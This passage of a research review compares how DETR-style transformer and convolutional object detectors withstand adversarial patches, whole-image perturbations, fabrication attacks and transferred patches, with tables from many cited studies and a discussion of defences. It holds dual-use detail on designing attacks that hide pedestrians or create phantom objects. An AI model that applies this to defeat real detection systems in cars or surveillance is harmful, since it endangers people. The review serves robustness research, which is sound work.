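where $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, together with a smaller term that rewards spreading the boxes over the image. They found that RT-DETR's queries resisted this loss. The slope of each term is about 12 at a confidence of 0.24 but only 0.002 at 0.05, so a query far below the threshold contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Among 8,400 YOLO candidates, some are likely to lie close to the threshold already, while 300 queries offer fewer such openings. For RT-DETR, the researchers switched to a loss that pushes every query below 0.55 upwards with the same slope, and kept the term that rewards spreading.

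The ranking of the three detectors is uncertain. A separately trained perturbation of the same strength raised RT-DETR's count to only 36.8, compared with 65.4 before. In that series, the tracker used with YOLOv10 slowed by a factor of 2.04, up from 1.59, which suggests that YOLOv10 produced more false boxes than in the table. The models also differ in size. The "n" versions are the smallest of their series, while RT-DETR-l is a large model.

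Gu and colleagues did not match the boxes to real objects, so the increase is the net change in the number of boxes, not the number of false ones. Many of the new boxes had labels such as "chair" and "umbrella", which a driving system could discard before tracking. None of the three detectors uses NMS, so the test doesn't compare RT-DETR with an older convolutional detector.

### Fabrication on YOLOv3 and SSD

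*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tests attacks on YOLOv3 and SSD, both single-stage convolutional detectors. The vanishing attack pushes the detector towards outputting no boxes. The fabrication attack treats the detector's output on the unaltered image as the ground truth and changes the image to maximise the ordinary training loss.

Maximising that loss creates false objects because almost all of YOLOv3's candidates are background. In an image with three objects, 10,644 of the 10,647 candidates are background. Each of these adds $-\ln(1 - C)$ to the loss, where $C$ is its objectness score, so the attacker can increase the loss by raising the scores of thousands of empty boxes. DETR's loss has only 97 background terms for the same image, and its training code gives each a weight of 0.1, so together they count for about as much as ten full-weight terms. Maximising DETR's training loss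 should therefore favour false objects much less strongly.

The fabrication attack lowered mAP less than the vanishing attack in four of five tests. On COCO, fabrication lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 54.89 to 5.89, while vanishing lowered it to 0.51. On Pascal VOC, fabrication lowered it from 83.43 to 1.41, and vanishing lowered it to 0.31. The exception was SSD with a 512-pixel input, which scored 8.34 after fabrication and 9.90 after vanishing. Chow and colleagues describe many confident false boxes after fabrication but give no count.

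These attacks changed every pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 8 brightness levels, and optimised each image separately. A later paper on the same attacks, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), also mentions universal perturbations for fabrication. Choosing a false object's class is a further task. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) observed that earlier targeted attacks relabelled objects the detector had already found.

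### AFOG on twelve transformer detectors

The broadest fabrication test on DETR-style detectors comes from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. Its attack, AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), changes the image $x$ to

$$x_{adv} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}(x + A \odot P)$$

Here $P$ is a perturbation of every pixel, $A$ is a map of weights, $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ keeps the result within $\epsilon = 0.031$ of the original. The attack starts with random values in $P$ and weights of 1 in $A$, then updates both for ten steps. The "attention" in AFOG's name refers to $A$, which concentrates the changes on vulnerable parts of the image. Unlike Attention-Fool, AFOG has no loss on the detector's own attention. Learning $A$ improved the attack by 15.1% on average.

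The general version combines a box loss with a class loss to push both boxes and classes away from the detector's clean predictions. The vanishing version replaces those predictions with an empty set and moves the output towards it. The fabrication version is meant to turn low-confidence predictions into confident detections, so it removes the usual confidence threshold of 0.5 when building the target set and sets every score in that set to 1.

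The table gives the COCO scores. DINO appears with seven different backbones.

| Detector | Clean mAP | General | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
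| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Fabrication attacks left detectors with between 3% and 26% of their clean score. AlignDETR and DETA look fairly robust under the general attack but not under the other two, so their higher scores under the general attack probably reflect a poorly suited loss. DETA's design may also be an exception, since the paper that introduced it is titled *NMS Strikes Back*.

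The vanishing attack left a lower mAP than the fabrication attack on eleven of the twelve detectors. Chow and colleagues found the same in four of their five tests on convolutional detectors, so the difference doesn't show that object queries resist fabrication. It may come partly from the metric, because a detector that still finds the real objects keeps some mAP however many false detections it adds.

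Among the models with a ResNet-50 backbone, the fabrication score falls from 9.8 for DETR with 100 queries to 7.1 for Deformable DETR with 300 and 6.3 for DINO with 900. The higher limit on the number of boxes could explain this, but the models also differ in attention and training, and COCO's standard evaluation counts at most 100 boxes per image anyway. AlignDETR has the same backbone and number of parameters as this version of DINO but scored 1.4, so backbone and size alone don't determine the score.

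### What AFOG can tell us about the two families

ConvNeXt is a purely convolutional backbone, and Swin-L is a transformer. With the same DINO head and almost the same number of parameters, the ConvNeXt model scored lower after all three attacks, and the gap was largest for fabrication (3.1 against 8.6). This suggests that a transformer backbone may help, but the comparison is imperfect because, according to the supplement to *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, the Swin model came from its original code repository and the ConvNeXt model from a shared framework called Detrex. The perturbed images for Swin-L also resembled the clean ones more closely (structural similarity of 0.867, against 0.834 for ConvNeXt), which could mean that the two programs prepared the images differently.

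Another attack almost removed the gap. When Jayasundara and colleagues pushed both models' encoders towards equal attention weights, the ConvNeXt version scored 3.98 and the Swin-L version 4.73. Their attack has no fabrication version, so the result doesn't show whether the larger gap in false detections is real. Both models use the same transformer encoder and decoder, so neither is a convolutional detector.

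The paper also tests the general version of AFOG on three convolutional detectors, using Pascal VOC. In the results table, mAP falls from 83.43 to 2.28 for YOLOv3, from 76.11 to 0.50 for SSD and from 67.37 to 2.38 for Faster R-CNN. The accompanying text gives slightly different final scores of 2.62 for YOLOv3 and 2.07 for Faster R-CNN. The paper reports no fabrication results for these detectors.

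The closest available comparison is therefore between different papers. TOG's fabrication attack left YOLOv3 with 11% of its clean COCO score, and AFOG's left DETR-R50 with 23%. Both attacks used ten steps and the same limit on pixel changes, but their losses differ. YOLOv3's clean score of 54.89 also matches its usual AP50, while DETR's 42.1 is the stricter COCO score, so we can't tell from these percentages which detector is easier to fill with false objects.

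The mAP scores in AFOG's results do not count false boxes. Suppose the fabrication attack worked perfectly on DETR, so that all 100 queries reported an object with equal confidence and seven of those objects were real. About 7% of the boxes would be correct, and mAP would be very roughly 7 or less. DETR-R50's score of 9.8 is close to that, but it could equally have reached 9.8 by losing most of the real objects and adding few false ones.

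In one failed attack, the general version of AFOG produced many false detections around a distant person at the left of the image but did not hide the main subject.

### Patches that create objects

AFOG, TOG's attacks and the flooding test on RT-DETR all alter the whole image, so their success doesn't show that a small patch could make DETR report many false objects.

There is little evidence from patches. DPatch's targeted mode makes a convolutional detector report the patch as an object of a chosen class, and Alam and colleagues saw misplaced boxes after their patch attack on MVDeTr. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023) uses stickers to compare DETR, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, but it mainly tests whether the detectors still recognise partly covered objects. A limited search found no patch optimised to create false detections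 in a DETR-style detector. Gu and colleagues leave patches to future work.

Their loss for RT-DETR would be a good starting point because it needs only the confidence scores and centres of the predicted boxes, which both kinds of detector provide. An experimenter could use it to train one 64-pixel patch against DETR and another against a Faster R-CNN with the same ResNet-50 backbone. The experimenter should set the confidence thresholds so that both detectors produce the same number of false boxes per clean image, and use a plain grey patch as the control. The results should list false boxes at the patch, false boxes elsewhere and missed real objects separately.

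The scene and the target class would both affect the result. In *Can't Slow me Down*, a whole-image attack created phantom cars more easily than phantom boats on a racing track, but boats more easily than cars on a beach. On a plain black image, the two were equally easy to create. A patch that fails to create a boat on a road might still create a car there, so the test should include several classes in each kind of scene.

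Training the same DETR with 100 and 300 queries would show whether the ceiling on the number of detections matters. The ceiling would limit the patch only if the attack activated nearly all the queries, but even the whole-image attack on RT-DETR left almost four fifths of them below the threshold.

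## Tests of both kinds of detector under the same attack

In each of five studies, researchers ran the same attack on transformer-based and convolutional detectors, but the results conflict. In two studies, a DETR-style detector lost far more accuracy than the convolutional ones. In two others, the transformer-based detector did better, and in the fifth there was little difference. The transformer designs varied across the studies, and the attackers' capabilities ranged from pasting arbitrary stickers to full access to the detector's gradients.

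### Random stickers on DETR, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN

In *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, Zou, Zhang and Wijaya pasted stickers of random size at random places in 128 images from the COCO validation set. They state that the detectors used a ResNet-101 backbone, although YOLOv5 normally has its own. In a separate test, they divided each image into a 10 by 10 grid and blacked out a random share of the squares.

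| Detector | mAP, stickers | AP50, stickers | mAP, 20% of image black | mAP, 40% of image black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 51.2 | 72.6 | 34.2 | 16.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 54.8 | 74.3 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 49.5 | 67.4 | 29.9 | 13.2 |

The researchers apparently did not optimise the stickers against any of the detectors. They define an operation that rescales a sticker and pastes it at a chosen location, but describe no loss or gradient steps. The test therefore measures how well the detectors work under clutter and partial covering, not their response to a patch designed to fool them.

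The clean scores for these 128 images are also missing. DETR scored 51.2 with stickers, while the same paper gives 43.5 for a DETR with this backbone on clean COCO images. Stickers are unlikely to have improved the detector, so either the 128 images are easier than average or the scoring was more lenient. According to the paper, predicted boxes that overlapped the target box by less than 50% were ignored. Taken literally, this rule removes many false detections from the score, including most of those that a sticker might cause. Without clean scores, we can't tell whether the ranking has anything to do with the stickers.

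In one example, DETR labelled a sticker as a person with 96% confidence. Zou and colleagues observed that a sticker could lower the scores of other detections if it overlapped an object, but not if it lay clear of the objects. They attribute the lower scores to attention moving from the object to the sticker, and show a map in which the sticker attracts attention. But an overlapping sticker also hides part of the object, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

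The harmless stickers still serve as an informal control for the corner attack by Lovisotto and colleagues, whose optimised patches made a DETR with the same backbone miss nearly every object. An unfamiliar pattern in the image is evidently not enough to disrupt the detection of objects far from it.

DETR scored slightly higher than the other two detectors when 20% of the image was black, but all three scored between 1.2 and 1.4 mAP when 80% was black. DETR showed no sign of being more affected by missing image content, so covering part of the image probably doesn't by itself explain the much larger losses that optimised patches cause.

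### DETR's main query

Zou and colleagues also counted how often each of DETR's 100 object queries makes a confident prediction. On the COCO validation set, a single query produced 7.5% of all predictions with a confidence above 0.8, compared with the 1% expected if all queries contributed equally. This "main query" was query 71 in the ResNet-50 model and query 68 in the ResNet-101 model. It mostly finds medium and large objects near the centre of the image. It accounts for a large share of the detected airplanes, trains, cats and bears, but not of the detected people.

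Deleting the main query's predictions lowered the ResNet-101 model's mAP from 43.5 to 36.7, a 16% drop. The loss is probably larger than the query's share of predictions because mAP gives every class equal weight, so missing a few bears can lower the score as much as missing many people.

Zou and colleagues conclude that this dependence makes DETR more vulnerable to attacks, but they did not run an attack to test this. An attacker could train a patch to push the main query towards "no object". The effect might be smaller than the deletion test suggests, because in that test the decoder had already assigned the object to the main query. If a patch suppresses the main query inside the decoder, another query may detect the object instead, since the queries exchange information in every layer.

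The deletion test suggests a loss of only about 7 points even if no other query took over, whereas Attention-Fool removed 52 points from a DETR with the same backbone. The main query would be an especially poor target for an attacker trying to hide people.

The imbalance seems to come from training. When Zou and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 model on Pascal VOC, query 71 received by far the largest gradients, so the other queries had less chance to improve. Dropping queries at random during fine-tuning lowered the test loss, but the researchers did not check whether it also made the model more robust.

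### One detector with two backbones

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network designed to resemble the Swin transformer, with 7 by 7 convolutions in place of self-attention. Mattei, Scherer and colleagues (2023) used this similarity in *Securing Tiny Transformer-based Computer Vision Models* to compare attention with convolution while changing little else. They put the smallest version of each network, with about 28 million parameters, into Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects. Both detectors had the same proposal network, used NMS, and were trained similarly on ImageNet and COCO.

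For each detector, Mattei and colleagues trained one universal patch to hide people. The patch measured 250 by 150 pixels before they scaled it to each person and pasted it near the middle of the body. Training took 120,000 steps with one COCO image per step and included small rotations and changes in brightness and contrast. The main part of the loss, which the attacker minimises, is

$$\mathbb{E}_x \left[ \sum_s \max(o_s + 1,\ 0)^2 \right]$$

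where $o_s$ is the objectness score of proposal $s$. A proposal stops contributing once its score falls below $-1$, so the optimiser concentrates on the proposals that still have high scores. A second term favours smooth colour changes.

The table gives the COCO score for the class "person".

| Backbone | No patch | Random patch | Patch trained on this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-tiny | 50.3 | 36.4 | 12.8 |
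| ConvNeXt-tiny | 51.4 | 34.8 | 6.7 |

The paper's abstract gives 15.2 for ConvNeXt-tiny, but the results table lists that as the model's score under the patch made for Swin-tiny.

The Swin detector kept about 25% of its clean score and the ConvNeXt detector about 13%. ConvNeXt lost 7.2 points more than Swin. A random patch accounts for 2.7 of those points and the trained pattern for the other 4.5. Mattei and colleagues trained only one patch for each detector, and results can differ by several points between runs of the same patch training, so Swin's advantage might not appear in a repeat of the experiment.

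Other evidence for this advantage is mixed. The gap between the two kinds of backbone was similar under AFOG but almost disappeared under the attack by Jayasundara and colleagues. Any advantage would come from the backbone and be weak evidence about DETR, because Mask R-CNN has no object queries and Swin has no whole-image attention.

### Four attacks before and after adversarial training

Mattei and colleagues announce a test of adversarial training as well, but they report no results for it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, carried out such a test on two convolutional detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS, and on DN-DETR, a DETR variant with a faster training method. Adversarial training teaches a detector on attacked images:

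$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\delta}\ J\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that most degrades the current detector's performance, and the outer step adjusts the detector's weights $\theta$ to withstand it.

PBCAT (Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training) changes training images in two ways. First, it gives each object's box a 50% chance of receiving a patch, placed at random inside the box so that the detector can't learn to infer the box from the patch. It divides the patch into 64 squares, keeps the half with the largest gradients, and changes their pixels by up to 64 of 255 brightness levels. Second, it changes the whole image by up to 4 levels. To save time, each backward pass through the network updates both the attack and the detector's weights.

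Li and colleagues tested the detectors with four attacks, each using the gradients of the detector under attack. PGDPatch optimises a separate patch for each object in a COCO image, covering 1% to 5% of the object's box. The researchers ran AdvPatch, the universal patch method of Thys and colleagues, on the Inria photographs. AdvTexture covers most of a person's clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT does so with camouflage, so neither is a patch in the narrow sense. For these two, the researchers pasted a computer-generated person into 130 background photographs.

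In the table, "whole-image" means AdvOD, an earlier kind of adversarial training that uses only faint changes to all pixels. The scores are AP50.

| Detector | Training | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 18.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | whole-image | 30.7 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 37.8 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
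| FCOS | ordinary | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | whole-image | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | ordinary | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | whole-image | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

With ordinary training, DN-DETR did worst against both patch attacks. AdvPatch left it with an AP50 of 2.4, compared with 37.3 for Faster R-CNN and 53.9 for FCOS. The clothing attacks reduced all three detectors' scores almost to zero, so those results can't be used to rank them.

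After training with PBCAT, DN-DETR scored 56.3 against AdvPatch, 1.7 points below FCOS, and did better than FCOS against PGDPatch. Faster R-CNN scored highest against both attacks, but it had received stronger training. For the other two detectors, Li and colleagues halved both the area of the training patches and the limit on pixel changes within them.

DN-DETR came close to FCOS under AdvPatch when its weights were different, so its weakness there is not a fixed consequence of attention or object queries. Part of the improvement may come from the backbone, because the adversarial training started from a ResNet-50 that had already been trained to resist attacks on ImageNet. Against adversarial clothing, FCOS did much better than DN-DETR under AdvTexture (55.1 versus 16.8), but DN-DETR did much better under AdvCaT (56.8 versus 26.0).

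Robustness to faint changes across the whole image can be a poor predictor of robustness to patches. In the whole-image rows, adversarial training raised DN-DETR's score against AdvPatch from 2.4 to 23.5 but lowered that of FCOS from 53.9 to 29.9. Training with patches alone did not help Faster R-CNN, which scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly less than with no adversarial training. Its score rose to 72.8 when Li and colleagues added the whole-image changes, and to 77.6 when they also selected the squares with the largest gradients.

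Li and colleagues report clean scores on Inria for Faster R-CNN (96.2 before PBCAT and 95.4 after) but not for FCOS or DN-DETR. DN-DETR's score of 2.4 under attack could therefore partly reflect trouble finding people even in the clean photographs. Results on a larger benchmark make this unlikely, at least for a related detector.

### Eleven detectors in a benchmark of defences

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compare defences but also report how each of 11 detectors performed without a defence. They made patches using the gradients of the detector under attack and pasted one on every labelled person in 1,000 images from Inria and COCO. They ran eight attack methods, including the one by Thys and colleagues, on all 11 detectors.

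The paper reports results for each detector but doesn't group them by family, and only one detector, "DDETR", is transformer-based. The name usually means Deformable DETR, but the paper cites the original DETR for it, so we don't know whether the attacked model used deformable or dense attention.

The table combines the patched scores with the clean scores from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. All scores are AP50 for the class "person". The last column gives the average score when NutNet, a defence that finds and masks suspicious image regions, processed the patched images first.

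| Detector | Clean | Patched | Share of clean score kept | Patched, with NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | 95.58 | 65.14 | 68% | 63.66 |
| YOLOv5 | 94.90 | 46.03 | 49% | 80.92 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.92 | 46.37 | 48% | 83.95 |
| YOLOv4 | 94.36 | 39.97 | 42% | 82.80 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.20 | 28.89 | 30% | 86.80 |
| YOLOv3 | 96.87 | 28.40 | 29% | 85.42 |
| RetinaNet | 96.03 | 25.84 | 27% | 82.75 |
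| YOLOv2 | 82.19 | 21.73 | 26% | 68.68 |
| SSD | 81.28 | 16.59 | 20% | 69.20 |
| CenterNet | 92.10 | 14.66 | 16% | 71.04 |
| DDETR | 92.23 | 4.56 | 5% | 66.56 |

DDETR again came last, although its clean score was close to that of several convolutional detectors. This result and DN-DETR's 2.4 are the best evidence that ordinary on-object patches can do more damage to DETR-style detectors than to most convolutional ones.

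The exact size of the gap is less certain because Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they combined the attacks into one patched score per detector. These scores average 30.74, but a separate table gives averages between 33.89 and 73.48 for five of the attacks. The 30.74 can't be a plain average over all eight attacks unless that table covers different detectors or images.

The convolutional detectors also vary widely. The gap between YOLOv7 and CenterNet is about 50 points, compared with only 10 between CenterNet and DDETR. The YOLO models improve with every version in the table, from 21.73 to 65.14, so changes in design and training within one family can matter more than the choice between families.

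DDETR might be vulnerable because few of its predictions fit the same person, so the patch has fewer to suppress. CenterNet, which looks for an object's corners and centre instead of scoring many overlapping boxes, also did badly. But SSD did badly too, and it has thousands of overlapping candidates, so having few overlapping boxes can't be the only explanation for low scores.

Every person in an image carried a patch, and a patch's influence can spread through attention, so a DETR-style detector may also have missed someone partly because of patches on other people. The published scores don't separate this effect from that of the person's own patch.

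The NutNet column helps to separate the effect of the patch's pattern from the effect of covering part of the body. A masked patch still hides the same area, but DDETR scored 66.56 after masking, so most of its loss must come from the pattern. DDETR still recovered less than Faster R-CNN, partly because the defence itself lowered DDETR's score on clean images from 92.23 to 86.25 but lowered Faster R-CNN's by only 1.36 points.

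### An attack that sees only confidence scores

All the optimised patches in this section so far came from attackers with access to gradients. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari and colleagues gave the attacker only the boxes, classes and confidence scores that the detector returns. Their attack, PatchBandit, optimises one patch per image against YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN or YOLOS (the plain vision transformer with learned detection tokens).

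At each step, PatchBandit chooses a position from a grid, using what it has learned from earlier positions. It then tries $M$ random changes $\epsilon_i$ to the patch and records how far each lowers the detector's confidence in the original top class. With these results rescaled to values $\tilde{r}_i$, the update is

$$P \leftarrow P + \frac{\eta}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \tilde{r}_i\, \epsilon_i$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Changes that worked well receive large positive weights, so the patch moves in their direction without the attacker ever computing a gradient. If progress stalls, PatchBandit enlarges the patch.

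An attack succeeds if the confidence in the original top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. The table compares the growing patch with patches of fixed size.

| Success rate | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that grows when needed | 77.5% | 89.7% | 59.1% |
| Fixed, 160 pixels wide (14.8% of the image) | 71.1% | 79.6% | 55.4% |
| Fixed, 80 pixels wide (3.7% of the image) | 48.2% | 66.2% | 36.0% |

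YOLOS was the hardest to fool in every row. The fixed-size patches allow a fairer comparison than the growing patch, which reached a median of 8.32% of the image on YOLOv5 and YOLOS but only 0.92% on Faster R-CNN.

The search for a good position contributed little. PatchBandit normally favours positions according to their distance from objects, their texture and whether they touch the image border. Without this information, its success rates were 78.9% on YOLOv5, 89.6% on Faster R-CNN and 61.3% on YOLOS, as high as with it or slightly higher.

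The detectors can't be ranked by how many queries (calls to the detector) the attack needed, because the reported medians are inconsistent. One table lists 1,079 for YOLOv5, 177 for Faster R-CNN and 290 for YOLOS, while another lists 49, 8 and 290. For both convolutional detectors, the first figure is about 22 times the second, so one table may list calls and the other search steps. If the 290 for YOLOS is a number of steps, the attack needed about 6,400 calls, far more than on YOLOv5. If it is a number of calls, the attack needed fewer on YOLOS than on YOLOv5.

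The results for Faster R-CNN are also inconsistent. The reported drop in confidence is 0.075, which cannot be an average or a median if 89.7% of the attacks lowered confidence by at least 0.25. The paper also does not identify the dataset or state the number of images. The ranking is consistent across patch sizes, but these gaps make it hard to judge how precise the success rates are.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues also printed a patch for a bottle and photographed it under four conditions. The detector, YOLOv5, had recognised the clean bottle with more than 90% confidence. With the patch, it reported a chair from the front and a television monitor at a tilt of 10 degrees. On two other bottles, it still reported a bottle, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but drew the box in the wrong place. The last two results do not meet the paper's criterion for success. The pilot tested only YOLOv5,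 so it provides no information about transformers.

The attack may have been less effective against YOLOS because good patches are rarer for it or because this kind of search is bad at finding them. The small gradients that hinder ordinary attacks on attention would also hinder random trials. An attacker who could compute gradients and used a loss on the attention logits might do much better.

### What a shared attack leaves unequal

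Running the same attack on several detectors makes the attack conditions more equal, but the detectors still differ in ways unrelated to attention. Only Mattei and colleagues kept the rest of the detector and its training nearly constant. Li and colleagues took their ordinary detectors ready-made from a software library and did not match their training. The models in the PatchBandit test differ in backbone, prediction method and training at once. REAP and PADetBench, two benchmarks built around road scenes, also include both families, but testing more detectors doesn't by itself separate the effects of these differences.

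Training can be just as important. Most of these detectors learned from COCO, but they may have made different numbers of passes through it, with different crops and distortions of the images. Training with PBCAT changed DN-DETR's score against AdvPatch by almost 54 points without changing its architecture, so a difference of 10 or 20 points between two ready-made models could easily come from how they were trained.

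Image size is a problem in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, who scaled or padded every image to 416 by 416 pixels. YOLOv3 commonly works at this size, while the original DETR experiments used much larger images. Since DETR is weaker on small objects, distant people may be easier to hide from it at low resolution. DDETR's clean AP of 92.23 limits how much low resolution can explain, but a detector can have a high clean AP while detecting distant people with low confidence, and a slight disturbance can then make it miss them.

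Differences in clean accuracy also make points lost harder to compare. A detector that falls from 90 to 45 loses more points than one that falls from 50 to 10, but it keeps half its score, while the other keeps a fifth. The share of the clean score that a detector keeps is easier to compare, but it can't be computed for DN-DETR or for any of the detectors in the sticker test.

The choice of loss may also favour one family. A generic loss, which acts only on the detector's output, can understate a transformer's vulnerability, as the gap between the ordinary and attention losses on DETR showed. This bias could overturn the PatchBandit result, because YOLOS uses dense attention, which the attack never targeted. It is less of a concern for Swin, which has small attention windows. It hardly matters for DN-DETR and DDETR, because ordinary patches had already brought both below 5.

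However, tailoring an attack to one family also makes the test uneven. If researchers add an attention loss for DETR but use only the standard loss on Faster R-CNN, they have put more effort into breaking DETR. Convolutional detectors have components of their own to target. Mattei and colleagues' loss acts on region proposals, which DETR does not have. Thys and colleagues developed their loss for the objectness score of YOLOv2. To use it on a DETR-style detector, an attacker has to replace objectness with another score, and the choice of score mattered greatly even on YOLOv2.

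The fairest comparison therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. Using one loss for all detectors shows what an existing attack would do to each. To compare worst-case vulnerability, a test should use the same patch size, images and computing time for each detector, but let the attacker try several losses and keep the most damaging one for each detector.

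## Transfer tests: patches made on one detector and tried on another

Most of the attackers in the previous section had access to the victim's gradients. Companies that run surveillance systems or build cars rarely publish their detectors' weights, so a real attacker would more likely train a patch on a public model, the surrogate, and hope it also fools the victim. If patches transfer between convolutional and transformer-based detectors, the attacker doesn't need to know which type the victim is.

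A failed transfer is weak evidence that the victim is robust. A better patch could still succeed, since the surrogate may have been a poor choice or the optimisation may have stopped too early. An attacker who can query the victim also does not need a surrogate. The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, for example, uses only the scores that the victim returns.

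### Twenty-eight real-time detectors

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) ran the largest transfer test in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*. They used 28 detectors from the YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR groups, of which only RT-DETR is outside the YOLO family. They trained ten universal patches on each detector to hide the people in the Inria photographs, then tried all 280 patches on every detector.

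The loss was the highest score the detector gave any box, taken before the final step that maps scores to between 0 and 1. This was the objectness score for YOLOv7 and the class score for RT-DETR and most of the others. YOLOv10, which needs no NMS, has two sets of outputs, so the researchers added together the highest score from each.

In the tests, the patch lay in the middle of each person's bounding box and was 0.75 times as wide as the box's shorter side. It would cover 22.5% of a box 100 pixels wide and 250 pixels tall. Patches of random noise that covered the same area had a negligible effect on the Inria images but a much larger one on COCO, so covering the body explains part of the damage on COCO. Medium grey patches were unexpectedly harmful to all the detectors. Bayer and colleagues suspect this is because training often uses the same grey to pad images.

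The paper presents the results as heatmaps and written descriptions, which show which patches worked better but not by how much. Patches from most of the YOLO models lowered RT-DETR's mAP more than RT-DETR's own patches did. Patches from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 affected RT-DETR less than those from newer models. Patches made on RT-DETR transferred poorly to the YOLO detectors. Patches made on the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best, and the ranking of source models was similar on Inria and COCO.

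Patches trained on RT-DETR worked less well against RT-DETR than patches trained on YOLO did. With access to RT-DETR's gradients, the optimiser could in principle have found the same patch that YOLO produced, so it must have stopped well short of the best one. The poor transfer from RT-DETR to YOLO may therefore reflect badly trained patches more than a lack of features shared by the two detectors.

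It is unclear why the training went badly. The choice of score can't be the whole reason, because the same loss produced some of the strongest patches on YOLOv9. The problem isn't specific to transformers either, since YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models were also poor surrogates. Patches from most other groups even harmed YOLO-NAS more than its own did. One possibility is that the optimiser suppresses only the object query with the highest score at each step, while other queries start detecting the same person.

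### Is transfer easier in one direction?

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, measured how well patches trained on convolutional detectors transfer to RT-DETRv2, an improved RT-DETR. They trained patches on eight surrogates: six YOLO models from YOLOv2 to YOLOv5 (two of them "tiny" versions), Faster R-CNN and SSD.

One set of patches was made with T-SEA, an earlier attack that varies the images and the surrogate model during training so that the patch depends less on one model. The other was made with P3A, the paper's own method, which lowers the product of a box's confidence and its overlap with the person.

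The table averages the results over the eight surrogates. Cao and colleagues treat the detector's output on the clean image as ground truth, so an unaffected detector would have an mAP of 100. The last two columns give the share of images in which at least one person had no predicted box touching them.

| Victim | mAP, T-SEA | mAP, P3A | Person fully missed, T-SEA | Person fully missed, P3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
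| RT-DETRv2 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 39.1% | 43.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 34.2% | 38.4% |
| YOLO11 | 56.8 | 50.2 | 43.9% | 47.5% |

RT-DETRv2 was easier to fool than YOLOv8 and about as easy to fool as YOLO11, or slightly harder. Its object queries gave it no clear protection from patches made on convolutional detectors. The comparison did not include a grey patch as a control, so some of the damage may come from the patch covering people.

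The stricter measure matters because a patch can lower mAP by splitting one good box into several poor ones, without hiding the person. In some images, the detector drew one box around a person's head and another around the patch and lower body. A car would probably still brake in these cases. The P3A patch made on YOLOv2 reduced RT-DETRv2 to 29.85 mAP, the lowest score for this detector, and left a person fully missed in 42.2% of images. The patch made on the tiny version of YOLOv3 left a higher mAP of 56.47 but hid someone completely in 46.2% of images.

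In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in both directions and found the opposite asymmetry to the 28-detector study. Their attack prints a pattern on clothing that covers about 85% of the body, much more than an ordinary patch does. They placed computer-generated pedestrians in roadside scenes seen from above and measured how often the detector missed them. Patterns made on D-DETR, most likely Deformable DETR, succeeded against YOLO models in 74.1% to 74.7% of cases, while patterns made on YOLO models succeeded against D-DETR in 16.2% to 61.9%.

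D-DETR also looks like a good surrogate in their simulation of five kinds of weather. The pattern made on D-DETR had a higher success rate than the one made on YOLOv5 in all five. YOLOv5 was apparently the victim, so a pattern made on another detector seems to have worked better than one made on the victim itself, as with RT-DETR in the larger study.

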